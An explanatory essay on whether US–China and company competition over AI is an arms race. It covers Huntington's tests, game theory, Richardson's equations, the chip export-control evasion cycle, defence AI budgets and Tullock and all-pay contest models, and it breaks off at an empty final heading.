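# Arms races and regulatory evasion in AI competition between states and companies

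## What counts as an arms race, and who is racing in AI

An arms race is a build-up in which each side spends more because the other does, and each cares about its position relative to the other. Familiar military examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning that work on autonomous weapons could start "a global AI arms race" (Paul Scharre, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, 2021). The phrase has since spread to nearly all rivalry over AI, civilian as well as military, and people disagree about whether it fits.

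A second pattern, regulatory evasion, often accompanies the first. Governments write rules to restrain a competitor, and the competitor keeps doing what the rules were meant to stop. It may do so lawfully, by changing a product so that it falls just outside the rule (avoidance), or unlawfully, for instance by smuggling (violation). The governments then tighten the rules, and the competitor looks for new gaps.

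### The competitors and what they would win

Most companies at the frontier, meaning those with the most capable AI systems at a given time, are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their main Chinese rivals are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. A developer that gets ahead wins customers, whose money helps it train its next model. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

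Training and running these models takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute is expensive and physical, so company budgets and government rules tend to centre on it. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the US advantage at roughly sixteen to one.

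The large cloud firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build data centres and rent out the computing power. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* put the cloud market at $250 billion when it was published, and described AI as both a threat and an opportunity for the firms in it.

The US and Chinese governments both want economic growth and military strength from AI, but they describe their goals differently. In Washington, many people think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the belief that the first country to build AGI could gain global dominance, and quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Beijing's published aims are more practical. According to Transformer's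 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and aims to spread AI through existing industries to lift the economy and cope with demographic problems.

### Three tests

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The essential part for him was that each side reacts to the other. The US Navy grew in the 1880s and 1890s, but apparently without regard to any other power's fleet, so he did not count it. A state may also buy arms to help an industry or to reduce unemployment. Carried over from weapons to spending in general, the idea gives three tests:

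1. Response: each side's spending rises because the other's does. If one side cut back, the other would too.
2. Relative position: what a side gains from its spending depends on how it stands against its rival, so that a rival who matches the spending takes much of the gain away.
3. Restraint: both sides would rather hold back together than escalate together.

The restraint test goes beyond Huntington's definition. It matters because one side may welcome escalation. A rich state that expects to exhaust a poorer one will reject mutual limits, even if the poorer state wants them.

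The tests rule out several things that resemble arms races. Two countries that wire their cities for electricity in the same decade are investing in parallel and fail the response test, because each would do so even if the other did not exist. Ordinary business competition is harder to distinguish from an arms race, because firms do react to each other, and two shops in a price war would both like it to end. But a bakery's new oven bakes bread that customers will pay for even if the bakery across the road buys the same oven. The more an investment keeps its value when rivals match it, the less it resembles an arms race. Passing the restraint test does not show that the public loses, because the test concerns only what the competitors want. Competition law forbids cartels because customers often gain from rivalry that the sellers would like to stop.

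Unlike a one-time race, an arms race has no finish line where somebody wins and the spending stops. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 with notes on the thirteen races he listed. Of the twelve that had ended, five led to war, three ended in arms control agreements and four petered out. Much American talk about AI still assumes a finish line. RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes a US government that treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no clear end point and no medal for coming first. If Wang is right, a country that reaches some milestone first will have to keep spending to stay ahead.

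### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Rivals who would both prefer restraint may still fail to achieve it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a standard explanation. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to hold back or to race. The table ranks the outcomes for each company, with higher numbers better.

| | B holds back | B races |
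|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its own choice alone. A company that stopped racing by itself would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 3 to 5 by breaking it. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for testifying against the other.

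If racing against a restrained rival brought only 2 instead of 5, neither company would want to break a truce, so mutual restraint would also be an equilibrium. Each company would then need only to trust the other to keep the truce. In an encyclopedia entry, *Arms Race*, the political scientist George Downs writes that different patterns of incentives have driven different historical arms races, and that no single strategy answers them all. Calling AI competition an arms race therefore leaves open whether it is a prisoner's dilemma. The table also cannot show spending that climbs step by step as each side responds to the other, because it has only two moves and one is always better. Showing that takes a model with many levels of spending.

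### Three cases

If two cloud firms each see orders for computing power rise by half and build data centres to meet them, their budgets rise together, but neither is responding to the other, so the case fails the response test. Sequoia Capital's essay argues that the real building boom is different: "Every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up." It contrasts this with a hypothetical firm that controls the only AI company in the world and knows that AI will be as important as the internet. That firm, the essay argues, would take its time. It would wait for revenue, see how cooling systems perform, and put data centres and power plants in the right places. Real firms hurry because land, power and labour are scarce and a rival may take them first.

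The thought experiment is useful, but it overstates how much of the waste comes from rivalry. A monopolist would build slowly partly because it can keep prices high, so some of the extra speed is what customers normally gain from competition. The essay has no spending data to separate that gain from the waste caused by rivalry. It concedes that overbuilding "may be perfectly rational" for firms rich enough to survive the losses, and it predicts a spillover to start-ups, which would get cheaper access to models without having paid for the spending. On this evidence the cloud firms pass the response test and probably the test of relative position. It is less certain that they pass the restraint test, since a firm that expects to outlast its rivals may not want a truce.

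Two governments that subsidise chip factories are a mixed case. Part of China's effort responds to American policy, but to restrictions on chip sales rather than to American subsidies. Liu and Widder (2026) report in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that Chinese state media argued the restrictions only force Chinese firms to innovate on their own. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, has warned that they give China a reason to make its own chips. Each government also has motives that would remain if the other stopped paying subsidies, such as jobs and a secure supply at home, and a factory goes on producing useful chips whatever the rival builds. The case passes the response test in part, passes the test of relative position only so far as each side fears dependence on the other, and may well fail the restraint test.

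Two companies come closest to a textbook arms race when each brings its release forward because the other did, which meets the response test. Being first has value only relative to the rival. If both would rather have spent the extra weeks on testing, both would prefer restraint. There is some evidence that company leaders think in these terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for pacing (advancing AI more slowly than is technically possible), but only up to a limit. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that the pace "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over China. He would slow down if his rivals did, or if they were too far behind to matter.

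### The dispute over the label

Scharre makes the fullest case against calling AI an arms race. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which is based on abnormal growth in military spending. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described the contest as an "adoption competition", in which militaries compete to put the technology to use.

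That argument depends on what one measures. On a narrower count, reported by Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. That is far above Wallace's threshold, but the sums are too small to move the defence budget as a whole, which is what Wallace had in mind. Scharre also anticipates the reply that private companies spend far more. He notes that most of that money does not go into weapons, so it cannot make an *arms* race. The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons, and locates the competition in industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. Both points are objections to the word "arms" more than to the idea of a race. Rivals can escalate over chips and data centres as they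 once did over battleships, and none of the three tests mentions weapons. Scharre allows that armies could compete in the speed of automated warfare until all of them are worse off, which he says would resemble an arms race in the biologists' sense, an escalation of adaptation and counter-adaptation.

Another objection is that a race needs two sides trying to win, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying. They find no secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in public that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who finds that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a US-China race. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places the actual race to AGI among companies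 based mostly in the United States. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in other areas. Its author, Kyle Chan, lists these in Transformer's article as efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

This evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so several of the sources rely on the same work. Outsiders can also see little of what Beijing decides, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars have to infer Chinese intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules.

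The argument for calling the competition an arms race starts from what the winner could gain. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, a government cannot safely wait to learn whether its rival is trying to build it. Sacks, who puts the American lead at six to nine months, concludes that "every month counts". An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes fierce competition over AI, "or even an 'arms race'", as an integral part of the US–Chinese rivalry. It adds that AI is central to Beijing's current five-year plan, which aims for a leading position in science and technology. American policy did respond to China under President Biden. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that his officials calculated every move to keep China from getting there first.

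The American government clearly meets the response test, while on the public evidence the Chinese government meets it mainly over chips. The case is weaker on the restraint test. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks points out that neither measure would restrain development. Nothing in the agreement shows that either government would spend less if the other did. The arms race label fits the leading companies better, though it could come to fit the governments too. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Liu and Widder describe how that story reinforces itself, with officials citing the race to justify spending and restrictions, then citing those measures as proof of the race.

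### The evasion cycle

An evasion cycle consists of a rule, a way round it, a revised rule, and a way round the revision. For example, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to fixed ratios of battleships and a ten-year halt in building them. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies lawfully built large cruisers instead. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers too, with a separate allowance for those with lighter guns. Japan then built large cruisers with light guns, and replaced the guns with heavier ones after it left the treaties.

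Rivalry feeds such cycles because it increases the gain from evading a rule. A company deciding whether to evade weighs that gain against the chance of detection and the penalty. When falling behind a competitor may mean losing the market, the gain grows while the penalty stays the same, so a fine that would have deterred the company in a less competitive industry no longer does. Evasion also intensifies the rivalry, because the side that wrote the rule sees its opponent advance despite it.

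Liu and Widder describe one round of this loop in AI. After the United States limited chip exports to China, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a version with reduced specifications, the H800, that it could still sell there. DeepSeek trained on H800s and in January 2025 released R1, a model that performed close to its American rivals. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused Nvidia of "skirting US export controls", and American officials took DeepSeek's success as a reason for more controls. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that Chinese firms should rely on themselves. Miller reports in *The chip war’s next battleground* that the US government restricted China's access to data centres overseas in November 2026.

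## How states answer each other's spending: Richardson's model and its record

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, wanted to know what causes wars, and he began work on a model of arms races while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Unlike a game with two moves, his model can show spending that climbs year after year. Its two equations express the belief of Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, that great armaments lead to war because each side arms in response to the other. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in the study of markets.

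### The two equations

Write x for the arms of country A and y for the arms of country B, measured for example as yearly military spending. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms change, so a value of 5 means that A is adding 5 units a year. Three things determine that speed:

- **Reaction (ky).** The more B has, the faster A arms. The constant k measures how strongly A reacts.
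- **Burden (−ax).** The more A already has, the more it costs to keep up, and the harder it is to add to it. Richardson called this fatigue.
- **Grievance (g).** This covers every reason to arm that does not depend on B's arms, such as an old territorial dispute. A negative g stands for goodwill.

The constants l, b and h do the same work for B.

The countries are at a resting point when neither is changing its level, so that both speeds are zero. For A, this means ax = ky + g, or x = (k/a)y + g/a. The ratio k/a is therefore the quantity of arms A wants for each unit B has, before grievance adds its share. For B, the matching condition is y = (l/b)x + h/b. Putting B's expression for y into A's, and the reverse, gives the resting levels:

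x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If all six constants are positive, both resting levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. The same condition makes the resting point stable, meaning that the countries drift back to it after a shock. Suppose B adds one unit. A then wants k/a more, and B responds by wanting another kl/ab. Each full round of responses is kl/ab times the size of the last, so the responses die out when kl is smaller than ab and grow when it is larger.

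Suppose a = b = 0.4 and g = h = 10. If the countries ignored each other, each would settle at 10/0.4 = 25. With k = l = 0.2, the formula gives 6/0.12 = 50, so half of each country's spending is a response to the other's.

| Reaction of each country (k = l) | Resting level | Course of the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Each arms for its own reasons only |
| 0.2 | 50 | Settles |
| 0.3 | 100 | Settles, but half as fast as at 0.2 |
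| 0.39 | 1,000 | Settles, very slowly |
| 0.4 | None | From equal starts, each adds 10 units a year without end |
| 0.5 | None | Each grows by more than 10 percent a year without end |

At 0.5 the formula gives −100, but a quantity of arms cannot be negative. A modest change in how nervous the two sides are raises the result from 100 to 1,000, so a race can look mild for years and then become very expensive without any new quarrel.

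When k and l are below 0.4, settling half the dispute (g = h = 5) halves the spending. Above 0.4, a smaller grievance only delays the growth, and to stop it the countries have to react less to each other or replace the grievance with goodwill. Goodwill works only if it comes early. With k = l = 0.5 and g = h = −10, two countries will disarm if each starts below 100 units, but will race without limit if each starts above 100.

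### The security dilemma

Richardson's k measures how strongly a country reacts, but it does not explain why a country that wants peace would react. The political scientist John Herz offered an explanation in 1950, which he named the security dilemma. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. They arm too, and the first state ends up no safer than before. Richardson had noticed that arms bought to deter a rival sometimes provoked it instead. Nikolaidou and Smith write that neither country is at fault once the process has started.

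The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether the technology of the day favours attack or defence, and on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can build a fortress without alarming its neighbours because a fortress cannot be used to invade them, but a tank division can be used for attack or defence. Jervis thought the situation was most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike. A model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) supports his claim about attack. As the advantage shifts towards the attacker, states must put more of their resources into arms to deter each other, and they become steadily worse off even while peace holds. If the advantage becomes large enough, war is the only equilibrium.

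It is hard to tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence. Software that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and computers that plan the protection of an air base can also plan a strike on one. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, requests $6.8 billion to put AI into systems for analysis, communication, manoeuvring and sensing, as well as business tasks. A Chinese analyst could not tell from that list how much of the money is for attack. The department also requests $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" but keeps the details classified, so a cautious rival would assume the worst.

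A further $14.4 billion is easier to interpret. It is for defence against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites, and most of it threatens nobody, although a country with good defences may feel freer to strike. The department points to a "huge gap" in recent wars between cheap drones and missiles and the costly systems needed to stop them. This suggests that drone warfare favours attack, at least until cheaper defences arrive. The balance is much less clear for AI used in cyber operations or military planning.

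The dilemma also assumes that both sides want only to be safe, which many people in Washington and Beijing would reject. If one side wants territory or dominance, its rival is right to be afraid, and restraint would be a mistake. Spending figures look the same whichever motive is behind them.

### What the statistics show

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it does in the model when kl exceeds ab, and he took this as support for the model. But exponential growth has other possible causes. Two countries' budgets can rise together for separate domestic reasons, as the cloud firms' budgets did when each firm met rising orders, and this can easily look like a race in a statistical test. Both countries might also be arming against a third. Smith calls this an identification problem, because different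 causes produce the same data.

Later researchers tried to measure k and l directly, usually by testing whether a country's spending in a given year depends on its rival's, after allowing for the country's own past spending. The best result came from India and Pakistan, whose military spending in constant dollars fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern broke down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear. The evidence for the earlier years is also open to dispute, because Ido Oren found in 1994 that the apparent race disappears in an alternative approach based on levels of hostility between the two countries.

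Regressions have found little sign of a Richardson race between Greece and Turkey, even though they are neighbours with a long quarrel and large armies. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) therefore drops Richardson's equations. It treats each country as choosing a high or low share of military spending every year, and estimates how likely the pair is to move between the four possible combinations. According to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, research on this pair has reached a stalemate because whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race depends on motives, which researchers have trouble capturing.

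Smith reports that most surveys of this literature find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. He gives several reasons why the estimates are fragile:

- Last year's budget predicts this year's so well that it leaves little for the rival's budget to explain.
- Researchers must choose what to measure (spending, its share of the economy, warheads) and which exchange rate to use, and the results change with the choice.
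- If a test fails, nobody can tell whether the theory is wrong or only the measure or the time lag.
- The same freedom lets a researcher keep changing the set-up until it confirms what he already believed.

Because of these weaknesses, both the failures and the successes are weaker evidence about Richardson's model than they seem to be. Richardson himself claimed little for the equations, writing that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

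### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson thought runaway growth in arms spending tended to lead to war. Professor Piaggio replied that endless spending would more naturally lead to bankruptcy. Richardson's historical count gave his view little support, since historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of the 84 wars he listed between 1820 and 1929.

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre borrowed, reopened the question in 1979. He examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. The study drew heavy criticism because Wallace had broken large wars into pairs of countries, so the First World War counted many times, and because critics could not reproduce his arms race scores. When Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules, about a quarter of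 the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

In the 1990s, Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement and found that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely. Her later work suggests that nuclear weapons may weaken the effect. Most specialists now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances but still disagree about whether the arms cause the danger. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that researchers should study arms races within long-running rivalries. Countries that have fought before are more likely both to arm and to fight again, so arming may result from the rivalry rather than cause the fighting. None of these studies covers a build-up in AI, and most of the wars in them predate the computer. They give a reason to worry about a US–Chinese race but no probability that could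 be applied to it.

### American and Chinese spending on military AI

In its latest budget request, published in April 2026 for fiscal year 2027, the US Department of War asked for $1.45 trillion, 44 percent more than the year before. Of this, $58.5 billion is for AI and the command systems that link the armed forces, and $54.0 billion is for drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems. The stated reasons vary by item.

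| Item in the request | Amount | Reason the department gives |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing centres (the "AI Arsenal") | $46.0 billion | "To win the AI arms race" |
| Drones and defences against them ("Drone Dominance") | $53.6 billion | "lessons learned from recent conflicts" |
| Forces and exercises in the Pacific | $11.7 billion | "paced to threats posed by China" |

The computing centres are the clearest sign of a reaction to a rival, although the department does not say which Chinese programme it is responding to. The drone money looks less like a reaction to China. *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the drones and air defences to the war with Iran, so in Richardson's terms much of that money counts as grievance. The heads of the Air Force and the Space Force, Meink, Wilsbach and Saltzman (2026), told Congress that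 they lack "the luxury of focusing on a single adversary".

A third country can upset a stable pair. In the worked example, two countries that each react to the other with a strength of 0.3 settle at 100. If a third country behaves the same way, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 0.6. This exceeds the burden of 0.4, so the three have no resting point, even though any two of them would settle on their own.

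China's side is harder to document. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of provoking competition among major powers and sharply raising its military budget, presenting itself as reacting. The paper divided China's own spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with no separate line for AI. Foreign analysts can count contracts and patents, but they cannot work out a yearly budget from these.

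These data do not permit an estimate of the model. Its equations contain six unknown constants, and researchers needed 36 years of figures from both countries to find a pattern for India and Pakistan. The American series has barely begun. The trade site Defence Blog reported in *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* that the procurement line for the computing centres showed no money in 2025 or 2026. The office that develops autonomous weapons received $225.9 million in 2026 and would receive $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government (2026) in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*. A statistician can learn almost nothing about a steady rate of reaction from a jump of more than 240 times in one year. Putting the new total in one series with the $1.8 billion that Transformer reported for 2024 would be worse,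 because the two figures cover different things and the large sums for computing centres and drones are to be spent over several years.

The figure is also a request, and about three quarters of the money for AI and autonomy falls in a $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass in a separate bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, describes disagreement over threats and strategy between the administration and Congress and within each. Until Congress decides, the figures show what the department wants, and departments commonly ask for more than they get.

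Even without an estimate, the model suggests that the most important question is how much each side wants relative to the other. The Department of War wants its computing centres to secure "a permanent strategic advantage". That might mean having 1.5 times whatever China has. If China is then content with half the American level, the product of the two ratios is 0.75, which is below 1, and the race settles. If China insists on parity, the product is 1.5 and spending never settles. Neither government has published such a ratio, but if both insist on being ahead, they cannot both be satisfied, however rich they are and however small their other grievances.

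### What the equations leave out

In Richardson's model, each country reacts automatically to its rival's arms, without considering what it would gain by holding back or whether its rival would do the same. Strategic models include these considerations. In one by the political scientist James Fearon, states may build until neither has enough of an advantage to make an attack worthwhile, or they may fight at the outset because they expect that building up to that point would cost too much. The peaceful build-up is more likely when technology favours defence. In another family of models, rivals spend to win a prize and weigh its value against the cost.

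The equations also contain no forecasts, since each side responds to what the other has now. Governments planning AI respond to forecasts, because a large computing centre takes years to build and what matters is what the rival will have when the centre opens. A government can therefore spend heavily to match a programme that exists only in its own intelligence estimates. If the estimate is wrong, that spending may still prompt the rival to begin the programme.

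Richardson's steady constants may also suit AI badly because AI may bring increasing returns, so that each addition is worth more than the last. A better model can help to build the next one, and copies of software cost almost nothing. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argued in 1999 that some new military technologies bring increasing returns. An arms race can then have several resting points, some high and some low, and an arms control agreement might move both sides from a high one to a low one. The leader's advantage also tends to grow, which pushes the weaker side towards different kinds of weapons.

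Sheikh and Aslam note in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that the model also simplifies by treating each country as a single actor with a single kind of weapon. In AI, this leaves out the private firms that build the most capable systems. The Department of War plans to supplement its own computing centres with commercial capacity, and it already gives its staff models from American companies through GenAI.mil. Those companies build data centres to serve customers and compete with each other, whether or not the military asks for them. A defence budget can therefore stay flat while a country's military potential in AI grows quickly. A rival that watches only the budget will underestimate the threat, but it may mistake a commercial boom for a military build-up if it watches the companies.

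## When rivals' spending cancels out: contests

Richardson's equations contain no prize, so they cannot show whether anyone gains from the spending. In contest models, rivals compete for a prize, and each pays its costs whether it wins or loses. A patent race is a contest because the firm that finishes second cannot get its research budget back, whereas the losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money. Similarly, an AI company cannot get back what it spent training a model that customers ignore.

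### Tullock's formula

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used a rule in which each participant's chance of winning equals its spending divided by total spending. If company A spends 30 and company B spends 10, A's chance is 30/40, or 75 percent. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that the same fraction can also represent a share of the prize, which suits a market that several firms divide.

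The rule determines how much a rational participant will spend. Let V be the value of the prize, x the participant's own spending and Y what all the others spend together. The participant's expected gain is

Vx/(x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending raises the first term by VY/(x + Y)². The participant goes on spending while that is more than 1, the cost of the unit, and stops when the two are equal. With n identical participants, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

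x = V(n − 1)/n²

This is the equilibrium of the contest. For a prize of 100 the results are:

| Participants | Each spends | Total spending | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that competitors spend trying to win it, is 50 percent with two rivals and 80 percent with five. As more rivals enter, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the prize's full value. A bigger prize also attracts more rivals. In Corchón's model, people choose between the contest and ordinary productive work, and they enter until the contest pays no more than the work. If the work pays 4, a prize of 100 attracts five participants, who spend 80 between them. A prize of 400 attracts ten, who spend 360.

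Rivals' spending cancels out in the sense that only the ratio of the amounts they spend affects the odds. If two rivals each cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each still wins half the time and is 12.5 better off. If A and B cut from 30 and 10 to 15 and 5, A still wins 75 percent of the time.

The rivals may still not cut their spending. Suppose two equal rivals agree to spend 12.5 each and B keeps its word. A then does best by raising its spending to about 23, which increases its chance of winning to 65 percent and its expected gain from 37.5 to about 42. B's expected gain falls to about 23, below the 25 it had before the truce. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each rival chooses how much to spend instead of choosing between two moves.

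Some other versions of the formula make the odds depend on the difference between the sums. Cutting 30 and 10 to 15 and 5 would then shrink A's lead from 20 to 10 and lower its odds of winning. Corchón finds these versions awkward because counting in cents instead of dollars would change the odds. His objection is weaker where the absolute scale of spending matters, as it may in AI, since a company may need a minimum amount of compute to build a given system.

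Rivals may also value the prize differently. If it is worth 300 to A and 100 to B, A spends about 56, B spends about 19, and A wins three times in four. A's expected gain is about 169, compared with 150 from tossing a coin for the prize, while B's is about 6, compared with 50. A would gain if both sides cut their spending by the same proportion, because its odds would not change, but it would refuse a truce that gave both sides an equal chance. Under Corchón's formula, a participant prefers the contest to the coin toss if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does.

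### The all-pay auction

In Tullock's contest the smaller spender still has a chance, but in an all-pay auction the highest spender wins for certain and everyone pays their bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries worked out all the equilibria in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996).

Suppose two bidders compete for a prize of 100, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If A always bid 40, B would bid 41, A would then do better with 42, and so on up to 100, where one of them would do better to bid nothing. The other could then win with a bid of 1, and the climb would start again. In equilibrium, each bidder instead picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of x beats the rival with probability x/100, so it wins x on average and costs x, for an expected gain of zero. The average bid is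 50, so expected total spending is 100, the whole prize. The total is the same with three or more equal bidders.

Rivals spend less in total when one has a clear lead. If the prize is worth 150 to one bidder and 100 to the other, expected total spending falls to about 83, and the first bidder has an expected gain of 50. Baye and colleagues point out that a higher valuation can also represent greater ability, so the model predicts the heaviest spending between rivals of similar strength.

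Tullock's formula and the auction belong to one family, in which each side's spending is raised to a power ε before dividing. The higher ε is, the more decisive spending is. Two rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25 in total when ε is 0.5 and 50 when it is 1, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction as ε grows without limit. Companies that sell AI to millions of customers with different needs probably face a low ε, since the second-best model still finds buyers. A race for a military advantage that no rival could ever overcome would be closer to the auction.

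Expected spending is an average, so rivals can spend more than the prize is worth in any particular contest. According to *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, two bidders in an all-pay auction together do so half the time, and the figure is still 44 percent when the number of bidders is very large. Overconfidence can make overspending systematic. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris, 2025) shows that total spending can exceed the prize when players overestimate the effect of their own effort. More overconfidence raises spending only up to a point that depends on the number of players, but it always attracts more entrants. In laboratory contests since Millner and Pratt's 1989 experiment, players have commonly spent more than the equilibrium amount.

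### Whose outcomes fail to improve

The claim that this spending does not improve outcomes is vague unless it specifies whose outcomes and what they are compared with. The natural comparison is a world in which all the rivals cut their spending by the same proportion.

- For the participants, outcomes do not improve if each has the same chance of winning in both worlds.
- For customers, they do not improve if the products would be just as good, as cheap and as early in the world with less spending.
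- For third parties, who neither compete nor buy, they do not improve if nobody outside the contest learns or gains anything from it. Third parties can also lose, for instance when a data centre raises the neighbours' electricity bills.

Spending can fail the participants and still serve everyone else, as a price war between two shops serves the customers of both.

Spending may also enlarge the prize, as better AI models attract new users. Corchón models this by letting each unit spent add a fixed amount to the prize. If each unit adds 0.5 to a prize that starts at 100, two rivals spend 50 each instead of 25. The prize grows to 150, but each rival still ends with an expected gain of 25. The rivals' extra spending equals the increase in the prize, so a growing market does not by itself make them better off.

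Customers may lose if the prize is a monopoly. Posner (1974) argued in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* that economists had counted only the loss from customers whom high prices drive away, and had treated the extra money remaining customers pay as a harmless gain for the seller. If firms compete to become the monopolist, they will spend up to the value of that gain. In Corchón's simplest example, this spending raises the loss from 25 percent of the benefit the market could provide to 75 percent. That figure assumes that the contest uses up the entire prize, which he warns is far from a general rule.

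### Transfers and resources used up

Money that one party spends may just move to another. Suppose an AI researcher earns $1 million a year, and a rival company hires her for $5 million to do the same work. The extra $4 million is a transfer from her new employer to her, so society has as much as before. The contest does use up the recruiters' and lawyers' time, and any work lost if she is less useful in her new job. By contrast, the electricity a company uses to train a model is consumed.

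Most AI spending is partly a transfer and partly a use of real resources. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, two thirds of the price is a transfer to the chip company's owners, and the rest pays for materials, machines and labour that could have made something else. Rent dissipation measured by what the participants spend therefore overstates the loss to society. When a company spends its expected profit on salaries and expensive chips, much of that money goes to its employees and the chip company's owners.

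Transfers can still cause waste indirectly. Posner gives the example of theft, which only moves goods from one owner to another but leads some people to become thieves and others to spend money on protection. Large salaries for AI researchers may similarly draw able people out of medicine or teaching. Society then loses the work they would have done there, and their salaries are a poor measure of that loss.

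### The spillover objection

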